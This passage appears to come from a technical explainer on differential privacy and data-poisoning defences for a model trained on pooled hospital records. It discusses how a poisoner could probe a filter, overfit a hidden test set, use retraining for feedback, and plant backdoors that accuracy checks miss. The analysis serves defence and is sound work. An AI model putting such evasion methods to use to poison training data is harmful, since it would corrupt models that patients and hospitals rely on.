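Protecting a whole participant is more practical in a public pool with 100,000 contributors than among four hospitals, where hiding one means hiding a large share of all the data. If each contributor to the pool may supply at most ten files, noise with a scale of 10 hides everything any one of them supplied, and totals across the pool can still be accurate.

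For medical records, it may be more useful to count patients than entries. Protecting a patient with forty entries takes forty times the noise if the enclave counts entries, but no extra noise if it groups each patient's entries and counts matched patients. The grouping has to be reliable, because the enclave may treat one person as several if hospitals spell the name differently.

### What noise leaves open to a poisoner

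Differential privacy limits how much the verdict on a submission can change when the pool changes, but it lets the verdict depend to any degree on the submission itself, as with the private payment scores that Fu and colleagues describe. A filter can therefore reject every crude batch of poison and accept every well-disguised one without using any of the privacy budget. A verdict that barely depended on the submission would be useless to an honest hospital, but this dependence also lets a poisoner keep searching for a version that passes.

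A privacy budget therefore can't replace a limit on submissions. The sparse vector technique can give a poisoner an unlimited number of "below" answers. The budget doesn't cover settings that the hospitals chose by hand, and noise often only slightly blurs settings that the enclave calculated from the pool. In the earlier example with an average age, noise with a scale of 0.02 years was enough for privacy, but knowing the age limit to within a few hundredths of a year would be almost as useful to a poisoner as knowing it exactly.

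Differentially private verdicts can also leak general facts about the pool. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. The result may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, but they don't count this as a breach of the smoker's privacy because it would have happened whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, a contributor could learn the average age of the pool's patients from the verdicts. The patients would still be protected, but the hospitals might consider that figure a business secret.

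Noise does help against a poisoner who tries to overfit a hidden test set. In this case, the records to protect are the test records. Suppose all the verdicts together satisfy differential privacy when one test record replaces another. Swapping a test record for a fresh one then changes the probability of the attacker choosing any particular final submission by a factor of at most e^ε. The submission therefore can't be much better suited to the records in the test than to new ones:

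average test accuracy ≤ e^ε · average true accuracy

At ε = 0.1, a submission whose true accuracy is 50% can average at most 55.3% on the test. This holds no matter how many verdicts the attacker received, provided their total ε stays within 0.1 and nobody can roll back the enclave. The noisy version of the Ladder relies on the same principle. Like the other limits on overfitting, this one doesn't help against a backdoor that the test never triggers.

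### If nobody gets a verdict

Withholding every verdict doesn't stop either leak, because the filter's decisions still determine what the model learns. Debenedetti and colleagues identified up to 98% of their targets by querying a trained model, without seeing whether the filter had accepted anything. In Wahdany and colleagues' study of data selection, five planted examples left a detectable trace in a model without making it less useful. A hospital that checked only the model's accuracy would probably not notice the planted examples.

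A poisoner can learn more from testing the trained model than from a verdict. Acceptance shows only that a batch passed the filter, while a test can show whether the poison works. If the hospitals train only once, the attacker finds this out too late to improve the batch. Monthly retraining, with each version released, gives the attacker delayed feedback that can be used to adjust the next upload.

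Withholding verdicts also doesn't stop blind attempts. The attacker with 100 independent tries is as likely as before to get poison into the pool. An honest hospital that used the wrong units may never learn that the filter discarded its data.

To protect patients from attacks on the model, the hospitals would need a privacy guarantee that covers filtering and training as one procedure, which DP-SGD alone doesn't provide. Such a guarantee would also limit the damage from small amounts of poison. With ε = 0.1 for each record, ten poisoned records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e (about 2.7), so a 1% chance that the model shows some harmful behaviour could rise to at most 2.7%. With 50 poisoned records the factor is 148, which puts the limit above 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts that behaviour.
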